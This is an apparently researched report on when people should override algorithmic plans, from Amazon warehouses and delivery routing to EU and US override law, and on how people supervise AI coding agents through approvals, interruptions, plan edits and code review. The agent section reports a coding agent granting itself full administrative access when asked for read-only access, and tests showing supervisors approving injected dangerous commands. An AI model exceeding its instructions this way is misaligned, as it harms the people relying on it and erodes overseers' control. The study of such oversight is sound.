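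In the 2010s, Amazon gave its employees less discretion over purchasing but still let them override its software. Los Angeles Times' *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018), a Bloomberg story, describes an initiative called "hands off the wheel", which had algorithms forecast demand, order stock and negotiate prices. At first, employees could easily override the software. If a brand told a manager about a coming marketing campaign, the manager could order more than the algorithm proposed. Later, employees had to justify each override, and they became reluctant to override the software.

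Current and former employees told Bloomberg that Amazon discouraged overrides as the software proved precise, and one former manager called it "a better model". That may be true, but we can't confirm it from the number of overrides. Overrides would also have fallen if the software had stayed the same and people had wanted to avoid writing justifications.

Requiring a written reason also discourages overrides that do little for the worker, regardless of their value to the firm. Suppose writing a reason takes a driver three minutes. A driver who wants to finish near home and saves ten minutes by changing the route will write it, but one who could spare a colleague a 15-minute return trip tomorrow, with no personal gain, may not bother. Choosing a reason from a short list takes less time but gives the firm less information. UPS's key for questioning a route was more useful to the people who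 pressed it, because they got an answer.

An adherence score leaves people free to override but counts how often they do. Amazon's experience with its software engineers suggests that people may try to game such a score. Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, reports that the company closed an internal leaderboard of AI use because of "tokenmaxxing". KTRH's *Amazon Warns Their Workers to Stop "Tokenmaxxing" Padding Their Ai Usage* (2026) defines the term as padding one's use of AI to look productive, and adds that employers who had encouraged heavy use now faced huge bills.

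Neely (2026), in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, discusses the memo that accompanied Amazon's new guideline for its engineers. The memo calls usage and adoption rates deeply flawed measures. It says engineers who find that AI does not help with their work should document why and tell their colleagues and manager. But it also recommends watching the tenth percentile of adoption to find teams that are not embracing the tools. Neely asks whether a reviewer can tell engineers who are resisting the tools from those who have found that the tools don't help.

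A percentile makes this harder, because a tenth of the teams will fall below the tenth percentile even if every team uses the tools sensibly. If a delivery firm watched the least adherent tenth of its drivers, it would find some who are stubborn and some who work where the map is wrong. The comparison is loose, because using an AI tool differs from following a plan. But Amazon at least asked its engineers to report when the tool did not help, and an adherence score alone does not include such reports.

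Scoring workers on the result the firm wants can reduce overrides. Managers at Zara's franchises followed more of the algorithm's recommendations after they could compare their clearance revenue with the previous year's, even though Zara had not made adherence a goal in itself.

Firms can also tie bonuses to either adherence or results. Suppose a firm pays drivers $5 for each day they follow the whole plan. A driver who knows that a shop is shut until noon can arrive at ten as instructed, find the door locked and still collect the $5, while the firm pays for a second trip. A bonus for completed deliveries would reward the driver for using that knowledge, but it would not necessarily break a bad habit. Zara's managers already earned more when revenue was higher, and many still cut prices too far.

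### Discipline and false records

The 16 Amazon warehouse workers Cheon and Erickson interviewed described much stronger pressure. The tracking system measures the time between scans, and workers have to explain any gap of more than three to five minutes to a manager. One interviewee said that more than two hours of recorded inactivity meant instant dismissal. Some gaps are not the worker's fault, such as when a scanner logs its user out or a conveyor breaks down.

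Managers decide whether to accept a worker's explanation. One worker said managers sometimes believed the explanation and sometimes gave a warning, and others said it helped to be on good terms with managers. Strict rules for workers can therefore leave much to managers' judgment.

Workers also had tricks for getting around the system. A picker who received a route with widely spaced items could log out for five minutes, until the software reassigned it, then log back in and hope for a better one. This improved the picker's rate but left a colleague with the slower route. Another worker printed the barcodes for shelves and items and scanned them in one place instead of walking to each shelf. She said that without such tricks, pickers had to follow the computer's instructions and keep making the same trips back and forth. Her shortcut may have avoided pointless walking, but it also recorded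 visits she had not made.

Some managers falsified records too. One interviewee said they hid hours in the system so that their throughput, the number of packages handled per hour, would not look bad. The documents in the staffing case also mention hidden hours, but neither source shows how common the practice is.

Hidden hours can make the next plan worse. Suppose an area needs 110 hours to handle 1,100 packages, or ten packages an hour. If the manager records ten of those hours under another activity, the area seems to handle 11 packages an hour. Software that plans from these records will allow only 100 hours for the next 1,100 packages. The manager will then have to hide hours again or override the plan, and the override will look unjustified because, according to the records, 100 hours were enough last time.

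If managers can no longer change a staffing plan openly but can still edit time records, Amazon may see more adherence but learn less about how the plan works. This weakens the case for using enforcement to measure the algorithm. Workers in India similarly responded to reprimands for honest entries by recording fake delivery attempts.

There is less evidence on whether enforcing a plan causes injuries. The US Senate's health and labour committee (HELP) investigated Amazon's warehouses and described time limits for individual tasks, tracking of idle time and discipline for moving too slowly. It blamed the pace of work for injuries, and Amazon disputed this. But a warehouse could set an exhausting quota without enforcing the planned order of picks, or enforce the order while letting people work at a comfortable speed. Enforcing the order would be dangerous if it stopped people from avoiding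 a hazard, such as a blocked aisle, and research on quotas cannot show how often that happens.

It is also uncertain how restricting overrides affects turnover. In the three-week trial with 18 volunteers, pickers who could choose their next order reported higher job satisfaction, which might make people stay longer. The trial was too short to show whether they would, and it added a choice instead of taking one away.

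### Who has a legal right to override?

The main laws that affect enforcement give different rights to the worker who carries out a plan and the person who supervises the software.

| Law | Who gets authority to override | What the worker carrying out the plan gets |
|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive | Staff whom the platform assigns to oversee its automated systems | An explanation and human review of significant decisions |
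| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People whom the employer assigns to oversee a high-risk system | No right to override |
| California's warehouse quota law | Nobody | Protection from discipline over certain quotas |

The Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as food couriers and ride-hailing drivers. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The directive requires platforms to have enough people to oversee the effects of their automated systems, and those people must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. It also protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing this job. Without that protection, a supervisor might be afraid to use the authority to override.

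A courier does not have the same authority. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists platform workers' rights to information about automated systems, to human review of significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions. A suspended account clearly qualifies for review, but a badly ordered list of stops may not. Review also comes too late to help with a route, because the platform has up to two weeks to reply and the courier must choose the next stop within seconds. The directive does forbid platforms from using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health, which could matter if a platform punished every departure from a route.

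Many couriers cannot yet rely on these rights. Workers normally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their member state has written it into national law, and all but four member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026). The directive does not cover ordinary employees of a warehouse or parcel company unless the company is itself a platform. Member states may extend the rules beyond platform work, but in May the German government did not plan to, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026).

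The EU's AI Act covers ordinary workplaces, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that allocates tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits, or that monitors and evaluates their performance. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or override an output and stop the system. EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the start date for workplace systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

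A route optimizer that uses only addresses and travel times may not be high-risk. A staffing tool is more likely to be high-risk if it takes account of individuals. The Amazon manager wanted the software to factor in which colleague was stronger, and in Europe that feature could bring the tool under Article 14.

Even then, an employer could satisfy Article 14 by giving only a few people in a central office the authority to override the plan. The picker would not benefit directly, and a floor manager would benefit only if the employer made that manager an overseer. Unlike the Platform Work Directive, Article 14 does not protect overseers from discipline for using their authority. It also does not apply to Amazon's pilot, which took place in American warehouses.

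American state laws protect workers more directly, but they address a different pressure, work quotas. Since 2022 California has required large warehouse employers to give workers their quotas in writing. An employer may not discipline a worker for missing a quota that leaves no time for meal breaks, rest breaks or the toilet, or that conflicts with health and safety law. New York, Minnesota and Washington have similar laws. In October 2025 California's governor vetoed a broader bill that would have restricted employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers.

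The quota laws would help a picker who falls behind because the planned route leaves no time for a break, but generally not one who meets the quota and gets a warning for collecting the items in a different order. A picker who changed the order to avoid a dangerous aisle would have to rely on workplace safety law, which concerns the danger and not the quality of the plan.

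## How much discretion should people keep over a plan?

A firm can permit overrides only for certain reasons, limit their size, or let people halt the work without rewriting the plan. The right amount of discretion depends on how often overrides help and how much each one gains or loses. It also depends on whether workers would still bother to gather information if the software made the decision.

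### When to permit an override

A firm should permit a class of overrides if

share that help × average gain > share that harm × average loss + cost of deciding

Workers and supervisors spend time considering each override. Suppose drivers make 100 overrides, of which 30 save 10 minutes each and 70 lose 5 minutes each. In 35 cases the driver's reason is that the next shop is shut, and 25 of those overrides save time.

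| Overrides | Minutes saved | Minutes lost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 30 × 10 = 300 | 70 × 5 = 350 | −50 |
| Shop is shut (35) | 25 × 10 = 250 | 10 × 5 = 50 | +200 |
| Any other reason (65) | 5 × 10 = 50 | 60 × 5 = 300 | −250 |

If deciding takes no time, permitting every override loses 50 minutes, while permitting only those for shut shops saves 200. If each of those 35 decisions takes a minute, the saving is still 165 minutes. With these gains and losses, and ignoring decision time, a class of overrides is worth permitting once a third of them help, even though drivers would then be wrong more often than right.

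The firm must be able to recognize the class of cases before it knows the result. "Shop is shut" meets this test. So did new car parts, for which merchants' overrides raised profit on products in their growth stage. The firm should measure the gains and losses with a fair comparison, such as one that blocks overrides at random.

Drivers may also learn which reason the firm accepts. If they entered 40 of the other 60 harmful overrides as "shop is shut", the whole saving would disappear. The fake delivery attempts in India suggest this is a real risk, so the firm might phone a sample of the shops to check.

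Sometimes people should keep full control of one type of decision. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency in which either a manager or an algorithm, chosen at random, gave analysts their lists of cases. Replacing the managers with the algorithm reduced the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points, perhaps because managers know which analyst is good at which sort of case. An agency that cares mainly about deadlines should leave assignment to such managers until it has a better algorithm.

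### Rare accidents and the right to stop

The 100 overrides in the example lose half a minute each on average. At that rate, 10,000 overrides lose 5,000 minutes, or about 83 hours of work. If just one of them prevents an accident that would cost the firm more than the value of that time, the overrides are worth permitting as a group.

A trial could easily fail to show that overrides prevent accidents. Suppose that blocking 10,000 overrides causes one accident on average. A trial that blocked that many would have a 37% chance of producing no accidents, and the firm might conclude that overrides only waste time.

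Accidents are a weak argument for letting drivers rewrite their routes whenever they like, because a driver can often avoid the danger by stopping. Stopping also takes less knowledge than improving a route, since a driver at the bottom of an icy hill only has to see that going on is dangerous. A dispatcher can then work out what to do next. The firm should therefore judge a driver's authority to stop by a different standard from everyday rewriting.

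A driver should stop if

chance of an accident × cost of the accident > cost of stopping

If a stop takes 20 minutes and an accident is as bad as losing 5,000 minutes, the driver should stop whenever the chance of an accident is above 0.4%, or one in 250. Close to that threshold, about 249 of every 250 justified stops will look unnecessary afterwards. A firm that punishes false alarms will therefore discourage stops it should want. The EU addresses a similar problem by protecting people who oversee platforms' automated systems from being dismissed.

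Stopping can also be dangerous, for example on a motorway or with urgent medicine in the van, and those risks have to be counted when weighing whether to stop. Some drivers may also stop to avoid heavy parcels. The firm can look for this pattern over many stops without penalizing a driver for a single stop that proved unnecessary.

### Between free choice and enforcement

Most overrides affect how long work takes rather than whether there is an accident, and firms can limit these without forbidding them. People may even use software more if they can change its output slightly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to predict how 20 students had done in a maths test, with a bonus for accuracy. Participants knew that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged.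 The share rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule half of the forecasts.

The size of the permitted change hardly affected how many people chose the model. In a second experiment, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not adjust it. When they could adjust it by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% chose it, respectively. People who could adjust the model also made smaller errors, because more of them used it.

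A delivery firm might gain less from letting drivers make small changes to a plan, because the study's participants again had no private information and could reject the model completely. Tight limits on changes suit workers who disagree with a plan better than workers who know something it leaves out. For example, a driver who knows that a shop is shut until noon gains little from being allowed to move that stop one place in the sequence.

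Workers can also contribute before the software makes its recommendation. *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* (Kawaguchi) describes a field experiment at a Japanese drinks vending machine business. Every week, an algorithm recommended products for each machine and learned from the sales. According to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023), revenue did not rise because workers mostly ignored the advice. An earlier summary (HKUST, 2022) reports that workers blamed the extra work for this, and that high performers were more likely to ignore the advice.

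Kawaguchi also tested a version that asked workers how well new products would sell and used their answers as the algorithm's starting estimates. Workers then followed the advice slightly more often, and high performers were now more likely than others to follow it.

Using an opinion as a starting estimate is fairly safe, because sales data can correct it. Suppose a worker expects a new tea to sell 50 bottles a week, but it sells 20. If the algorithm gives the worker's forecast as much weight as two weeks of sales, its estimate after eight weeks is (2 × 50 + 8 × 20) ÷ 10 = 26. If it always weighted the forecast and actual sales equally, the estimate would stay at 35. The benefit of higher adherence is less clear here, since Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul note in their summary of the experiment that ignoring the advice did not reduce performance.

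A short tip leaves most decisions to the worker. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, tested tips in an online kitchen game. Players assign chopping, cooking and plating to a chef, a sous-chef and a server, and try to finish four burgers in as few steps as possible. In the harder version, which had 1,011 players, the chef leaves after two rounds.

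The researchers' algorithm compared earlier players' moves with the best strategy and looked for the single rule that would help most. For the kitchen without a chef, the rule was "Server should cook twice". This frees the sous-chef for other work later, though it seems wrong because the server is slow at cooking. By the last round, 19% of the players who saw this tip matched the best possible result of 34 steps, compared with less than 1% of those who saw no tip or a different one.

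Earlier players recommended that the server cook only once. More people followed that tip, but they finished more slowly, so a high adherence rate doesn't show that advice is good. Another tip, that the sous-chef should plate twice, was part of the best strategy but made players slower than having no tip, probably because it distracted them from cooking, which was the bottleneck. Use of the server tip more than doubled over four rounds, so a firm that tests such advice for only a few days could underestimate it.

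It is harder to give a simple tip for real routes, because nobody can compute the best strategy when the data leave out things like locked gates. Still, some field evidence supports light guidance. In Peru, Ferreira and Cermeño León also randomized whether a case came with a suggested completion date, and having one raised timely completion by about 4 percentage points.

Software can instead offer a few good options, as in the small trial that let 18 pickers choose their next order. Suppose a driver can choose between routes of 60, 61 and 63 minutes. Choosing out of habit adds at most three minutes. A driver who knows that the 60-minute route reaches a shop before it opens can choose another and avoid a 15-minute return trip. But if all three routes reach the shop too early, the driver still needs a way to override them.

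Sometimes it is better for the software to give no advice. In an online experiment in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024), people made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with different recommendation algorithms. The best algorithm was designed for people who follow advice only when they are unsure, and people who used it did better than people without advice and better than any of the algorithms alone. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2021 review by Hemmer and co-authors in which people with an algorithm beat both people alone and the algorithm alone in only 16 of 53 articles.

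### Advice that people may ignore

Good advice can do harm if people follow only part of it, as when the dispatcher refused to send driver B. Suppose a driver's usual road takes 60 minutes. The software recommends a new road that takes 55 minutes, provided that the driver also follows a second instruction to turn off halfway. A driver who takes the new road but misses the turn needs 90 minutes. If θ is the chance that the driver follows each instruction, then

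average time = (1 − θ) × 60 + θ × [θ × 55 + (1 − θ) × 90]

A driver who always follows the instructions takes 55 minutes. The average rises to 58.7 minutes at 90% adherence and to 62.8 minutes at 75%, which is worse than having no advice. The new road is worth recommending only if adherence (θ) is above about 86%.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, provide a general method for choosing advice that people may ignore. It assigns a value to every situation that can arise:

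value of a situation = θ × value of the advised action + (1 − θ) × value of the usual action

The software values each action by counting everything that follows, assuming the person may ignore later advice too. It then recommends the action with the highest total value. In the driver's case, it would value the new road at 55θ + 90(1 − θ) minutes instead of 55, and recommend the usual road when θ is low.

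In the model, advice chosen this way never does worse than people's usual practice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, for any adherence level between 0% and 100%, advice that assumes perfect adherence can do worse than the usual practice by an arbitrarily large amount.

Firms can sometimes ignore overrides when they design advice. The best advice stays the same if people follow it close enough to 100% of the time, or if each decision has no effect on the next. For example, a planner who rejects the forecast for one product doesn't make the forecast for another product worse. The advice also doesn't need to change where people's usual action is already as good as the best one.

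If advice assumes that people will always follow it, the firm's loss depends on what they do when they ignore it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet simulated an operator who decides when to repair a machine. If the operator's habit was never to repair it, such advice did not reduce the return at adherence rates of 88% or more, but reduced it by up to 13.34% at lower rates. If the operator had the more sensible habit of repairing the machine only after it broke, the loss was never more than about 4%.

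The basic model treats every departure from the advice as a return to habit, so it underestimates drivers who depart mainly when they know that a road is closed. In the model, following the best advice more often can never hurt, but this assumes that the software represents the work accurately. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give an example in which a person who mixes the advice with habit does better than one who follows either alone.

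### How authority affects what workers find out

The rules for overriding a plan can also change how much workers know. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish the right to decide (formal authority) from effective control over the decision (real authority). A dispatcher who may reject any assignment but never has time to check one has only formal authority.

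Aghion and Tirole argue that workers put less effort into gathering information if a boss can overrule them. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt their model by replacing the boss's knowledge with that of an AI system. They compare how much a worker gains from finding out which options are good:

gain if the software decides = (1 − *E*) × *b*

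gain if the worker decides = (1 − *E* × *β*) × *b*

Here *E* is the chance that the software identifies the firm's best option, *b* is the worker's benefit from their own favourite option, and *β* is the share of that benefit they would get from the firm's best option.

Suppose a driver could phone customers before leaving to find out when they will be home. Let *E* be 80%, *b* be 10 points and *β* be 0.4. If the software decides, the driver's information matters only in the 20% of cases when the software has no answer, so phoning is worth 2 points to the driver. If the driver decides, it is worth 6.8 points. A driver who rates the effort of phoning at 5 points will therefore make the calls only if the driver gets to decide.

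Suppose the firm's favourite option is worth 100 points to it and the driver's favourite is worth 90. If the software decides, the driver doesn't phone and the firm gets 80 points on average, compared with 90 if the driver decides. But if the driver's favourite were worth only 70 points to the firm, the firm would do better to let the software decide. Discretion is therefore most valuable when information takes effort to collect and the worker wants roughly what the firm wants.

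Better software can even make the firm worse off. If *E* were only 40% and the software decided, phoning would be worth 6 points to the driver, so the driver would call. The firm would then get 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 90 = 94 points, more than the 80 it gets with the better software. Dell'Acqua similarly concludes in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a paper on recruitment, that the best joint performance may require lower-quality AI, depending on the people involved.

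This is a poor reason to make route software worse on purpose. At an *E* of 95%, the software alone would earn the firm 95 points. A firm could also pay drivers for useful information. Drivers learn many facts, such as a bridge closure, without extra effort, so they will know them whether they or the software choose the route.

Who has authority can also affect what workers share. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a worker whose aims differ greatly from the boss's is more willing to pass on information if the boss can't use it to overrule them. For example, a driver who knows a shortcut through an estate may keep quiet about it if the firm would respond by adding stops.

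Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement that resembles stop authority with the roles reversed. A worker may start a project without approval, and the boss can halt it later but does so only when a lot is at stake, because halting is expensive. If the software starts the plan and the worker can only halt it, the worker has a reason to watch for danger but little reason to look for a better route. A firm that wants its drivers to improve its plans therefore has to give them more than the right to stop a plan.

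### Fairness, skill and job quality

Some reasons for discretion hold whether or not it raises output. One is that people should not be blamed for decisions they could not change. A firm that forces a driver to visit a shop before opening time should not count the failed delivery against the driver. The firm can either give the driver discretion or accept responsibility for the result.

Giving people more discretion doesn't always make work fairer, because the person with discretion may be a manager. Workers may consider an algorithm fairer than a person, as those at Alibaba did. A picker may want the right to change their own route but prefer that a supervisor not decide who gets the easy routes.

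A firm's future output depends partly on its workers' skill, since it needs people who can cope when the software fails. Skill also matters to the workers, who can take it to another job. Software doesn't have to weaken it. In the kitchen game, players who learned that the server should cook twice also became more likely to have the server chop once, another part of the best strategy that no tip mentioned. They still had to work out the rest of the strategy themselves, whereas a driver who must follow a complete route never has to.

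Discretion can also make a job better. The UCLA Anderson Review lists privacy and being seen as a person with unique talents among the things workers lose under algorithmic management. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in a third experiment that people were more satisfied with a forecasting process when they could modify the model's forecasts, and that limiting the changes made little difference to their satisfaction. A little discretion may therefore provide much of the benefit, although a short online task is weak evidence of how people feel about a job they do every day.

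Aghion and Tirole's model suggests leaving workers the decisions that matter a lot to them and little to the firm. Each of the 100 overrides in the first example lost the firm half a minute. If drivers value choosing their own order more than the firm values that half minute, perhaps because they can have lunch near a friend, letting them choose makes the firm and its drivers, taken together, better off overall.

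## Does the evidence carry over to people who supervise AI agents?

Only some of the evidence carries over. The methods for judging an override apply to AI agents almost unchanged, and people who supervise agents share some habits with drivers and packers. But the measured gains and losses from changing routes, boxes and prices are a poor guide to the effects of overriding an agent, because an agent does the work itself and its supervisor has to notice a problem in time, often without seeing much of what the agent has done.

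Most of the direct evidence concerns coding agents, which write and change software. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the agent actions that the AI company Anthropic sampled from its business customers and outside developers for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

### How supervising an agent differs from driving a route

| | Driver with a computed route | Person supervising an AI agent |
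|---|---|---|
| If the person does nothing | The van stays where it is | The agent carries on, unless it has to wait for approval |
| The software's goal | A stated objective function | Learned in training, then steered by instructions |
| What the person sees | The street, the customer and the parcel | Often only what the agent reports |
| When a mistake shows | Often within minutes | Sometimes at once, sometimes months later |

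A driver can correct a bad route by driving somewhere else. A supervisor has similar power if the agent asks permission before each command, although clicking "approve" takes much less effort than driving to a wrong address. The supervisor's authority may be of little use if the agent runs without asking. For example, if the agent deletes a folder three minutes into a task and the supervisor first looks at the screen after ten, it is too late to use that authority to prevent the deletion.

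Engineers at UPS can look up the penalty for a late parcel and change it, but nobody can look up an agent's goals in the same way, and an agent may exceed its instructions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case where someone asked Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent chose a role with full administrative control, and an automated check caught the mismatch. A bad route mostly wastes time, but a mistake like this one could do harm that far outweighs the value of the task.

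Code reviewers can in principle read every line, but many rely on AI to help. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study, found that 79% of developers had used AI to understand changes or guide their review, and 25% had used it to decide which changes needed their attention. Unlike a driver, who can see a locked gate without the route planner's help, a reviewer may never learn of a problem that both the agent and the reviewer's AI overlook.

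Supervisors do have another kind of private information, because they know what they want and why. They may also know that a customer has changed their mind, or that a colleague is about to replace the program the agent is repairing.

Feedback on an agent's work varies more than feedback on a route. A mistake that crashes a program shows up as soon as someone runs it, but a security flaw may go unnoticed for a year. Anthropic points out that people can test and review software more easily than work in law, medicine or finance. Results from coding may therefore make supervision look easier than it is in other fields.

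It is easier with agents than in delivery to find out what would have happened under the original plan. A firm can often copy the files an agent is working on, run the original plan on one copy and the person's edited plan on the other, and compare the results. The firm would need to run each plan several times, since an agent may not do the same thing twice. The method doesn't suit actions with outside effects, such as emailing a customer, but Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the agent actions in its sample were irreversible.

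### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

Anthropic studied how people supervise Claude Code, using records from late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, the agent asked for approval before each action by default, but users could switch this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

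Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping), and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

Anthropic concludes that people move from checking every action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks. These users may also have been different from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

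Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). This resembles an information deviation, as when a packer departs from the plan because they know that a kettle is taller than listed. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these groups, so the percentages are approximate.

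The study didn't test whether the interruptions improved the work. Comparing interrupted tasks with uninterrupted ones wouldn't show this, because people interrupted complex tasks more often. The same selection bias makes overridden delivery jobs look slow. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The staff may have needed to intervene less because the agent had improved, so these figures don't show that the earlier interventions were unnecessary.

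Claude Code also paused to ask questions, and did so more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In about 35% of these pauses, it offered the user a choice between approaches. A route planner could likewise ask the driver whether a shop is open before setting the order of stops.

By August 2026, Anthropic had found that users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. Like other adherence rates, this figure doesn't show whether people were checking, because if nearly all the commands were harmless, approving nearly all of them was correct. To find out, the company had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run.

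Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic also gave the commands to an automated check, which blocked 89% of them. The published counts imply the following overlap:

| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

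Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the automated check alone. But the testers worked in an artificial environment and had no data of their own to lose, so a developer might look harder at a command that could erase a real database. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing most approval requests with the automated check. The comparison doesn't show how often the testers and the check would each have blocked a harmless command.

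Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% should concern anyone who relies on frequent approvals. A driver has to carry out each instruction, and so will notice if the hundredth leads into a river, but a supervisor can approve the hundredth command without reading it.

People seem to examine plans more closely than single commands. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. They may have more to contribute at that stage, since a plan concerns what they want done and a single command mostly concerns how to do it. But a high rejection rate doesn't show that the revised plans were better.

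### Editing a plan before the agent runs it

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people improve an agent's work by editing its plan or by stepping in while it runs. In a simulation, 248 participants used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Three of the six initial plans had flaws.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, correct each action as the agent carried out the plan, do both, or do neither. The table shows how often the final result was correct, on average and for three of the tasks.

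| What participants could change | All six tasks | Currency exchange (flawed plan) | Alarm (correct plan) | Trip to Japan (correct plan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 0% | 95% | 6% |
| Actions only | 53% | 0% | 89% | 23% |
| Plan only | 47% | 10% | 75% | 3% |
| Plan and actions | 56% | 13% | 82% | 22% |

The currency plan put two transactions into one step, although the agent could perform only one action per step. Splitting the step solved the problem, but few participants who could edit the plan got the right result. On the alarm task, where the plan needed no changes, being able to edit it reduced success by 20 percentage points among participants who couldn't correct the agent's actions and by 7 points among those who could.

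Correcting the agent's actions helped most with the trip to Japan, where the plan was fine but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. An approved plan therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will carry it out correctly. Across the study, about a third of the tasks with a high-quality plan still ended in a wrong result.

He, Demartini and Gadiraju conclude that stepping in during execution brings more consistent benefits than editing the plan, but their evidence is thin. The benefit was statistically significant only for the trip to Japan, and that analysis left out cases in which editing had made the plan worse. In the full data, being able to correct actions raised average success by 9 points for participants who could also edit the plan, but lowered it by 1 point for those who couldn't. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from repairing harmful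 edits. None of the differences in average success across the six tasks was statistically significant.

Participants also trusted flawed plans. Among those who couldn't edit the plan, between 79% and 97% trusted each flawed plan to produce a correct result. The researchers suggest that the plans looked right because their layout was clear and logical.

These participants were working on someone else's tasks from a written description, so they had almost no private information. A person planning their own trip may know that a child gets carsick, and could use that to improve a plan that looks perfect to a stranger. The experiment also used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than the models people use in late 2026, so its success rates are a poor guide to how current agents perform. The harm from editing correct plans may matter more now, because better agents produce more plans that need no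 editing.

### Reviewing code after the agent has written it

Developers also supervise agents by checking their finished work. A developer submits code changes as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before the changes become part of the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer.

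The company reached the goal in ten months. By then it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
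| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

People kept reviewing pull requests. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were later 310, and the number that received a written human comment rose from about 39 to about 65. The number without one rose fourfold, from about 61 to about 245.

Reviewers don't seem to have neglected code because AI wrote it. When He, Agarwal and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, AI-authored ones were as likely as others to get a human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers public code from 224 organizations, found that people typically reviewed AI-assisted changes less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the data by contributor, which suggests that it came mainly from a few people who submit a lot of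 code. The main problem at the software company was also the volume of work.

It is unclear how much the missing reviews would have improved the code. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were not noticeably more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the lost comments had rarely prevented serious errors, or the automated reviewers caught the same ones. But reversals are a crude measure because they miss slow-growing problems, such as working code that nobody at the company understands. He, Agarwal and colleagues treat their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and say they can't rule out other harms.

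A company could measure the value of human review more directly by having a person as well as the automated reviewer check a random half of its low-risk pull requests, then comparing the number of defects in each half over the following year. Like Zalando's pilot, the trial would leave out riskier cases.

### Are people and AI better together?

Before agents became common, most researchers studied people who received one recommendation at a time. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. To put the results on one scale, they used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

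*g* = difference in average performance ÷ standard deviation of performance

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks from a study by Cabrera and co-authors. The figures show the share of correct answers.

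| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

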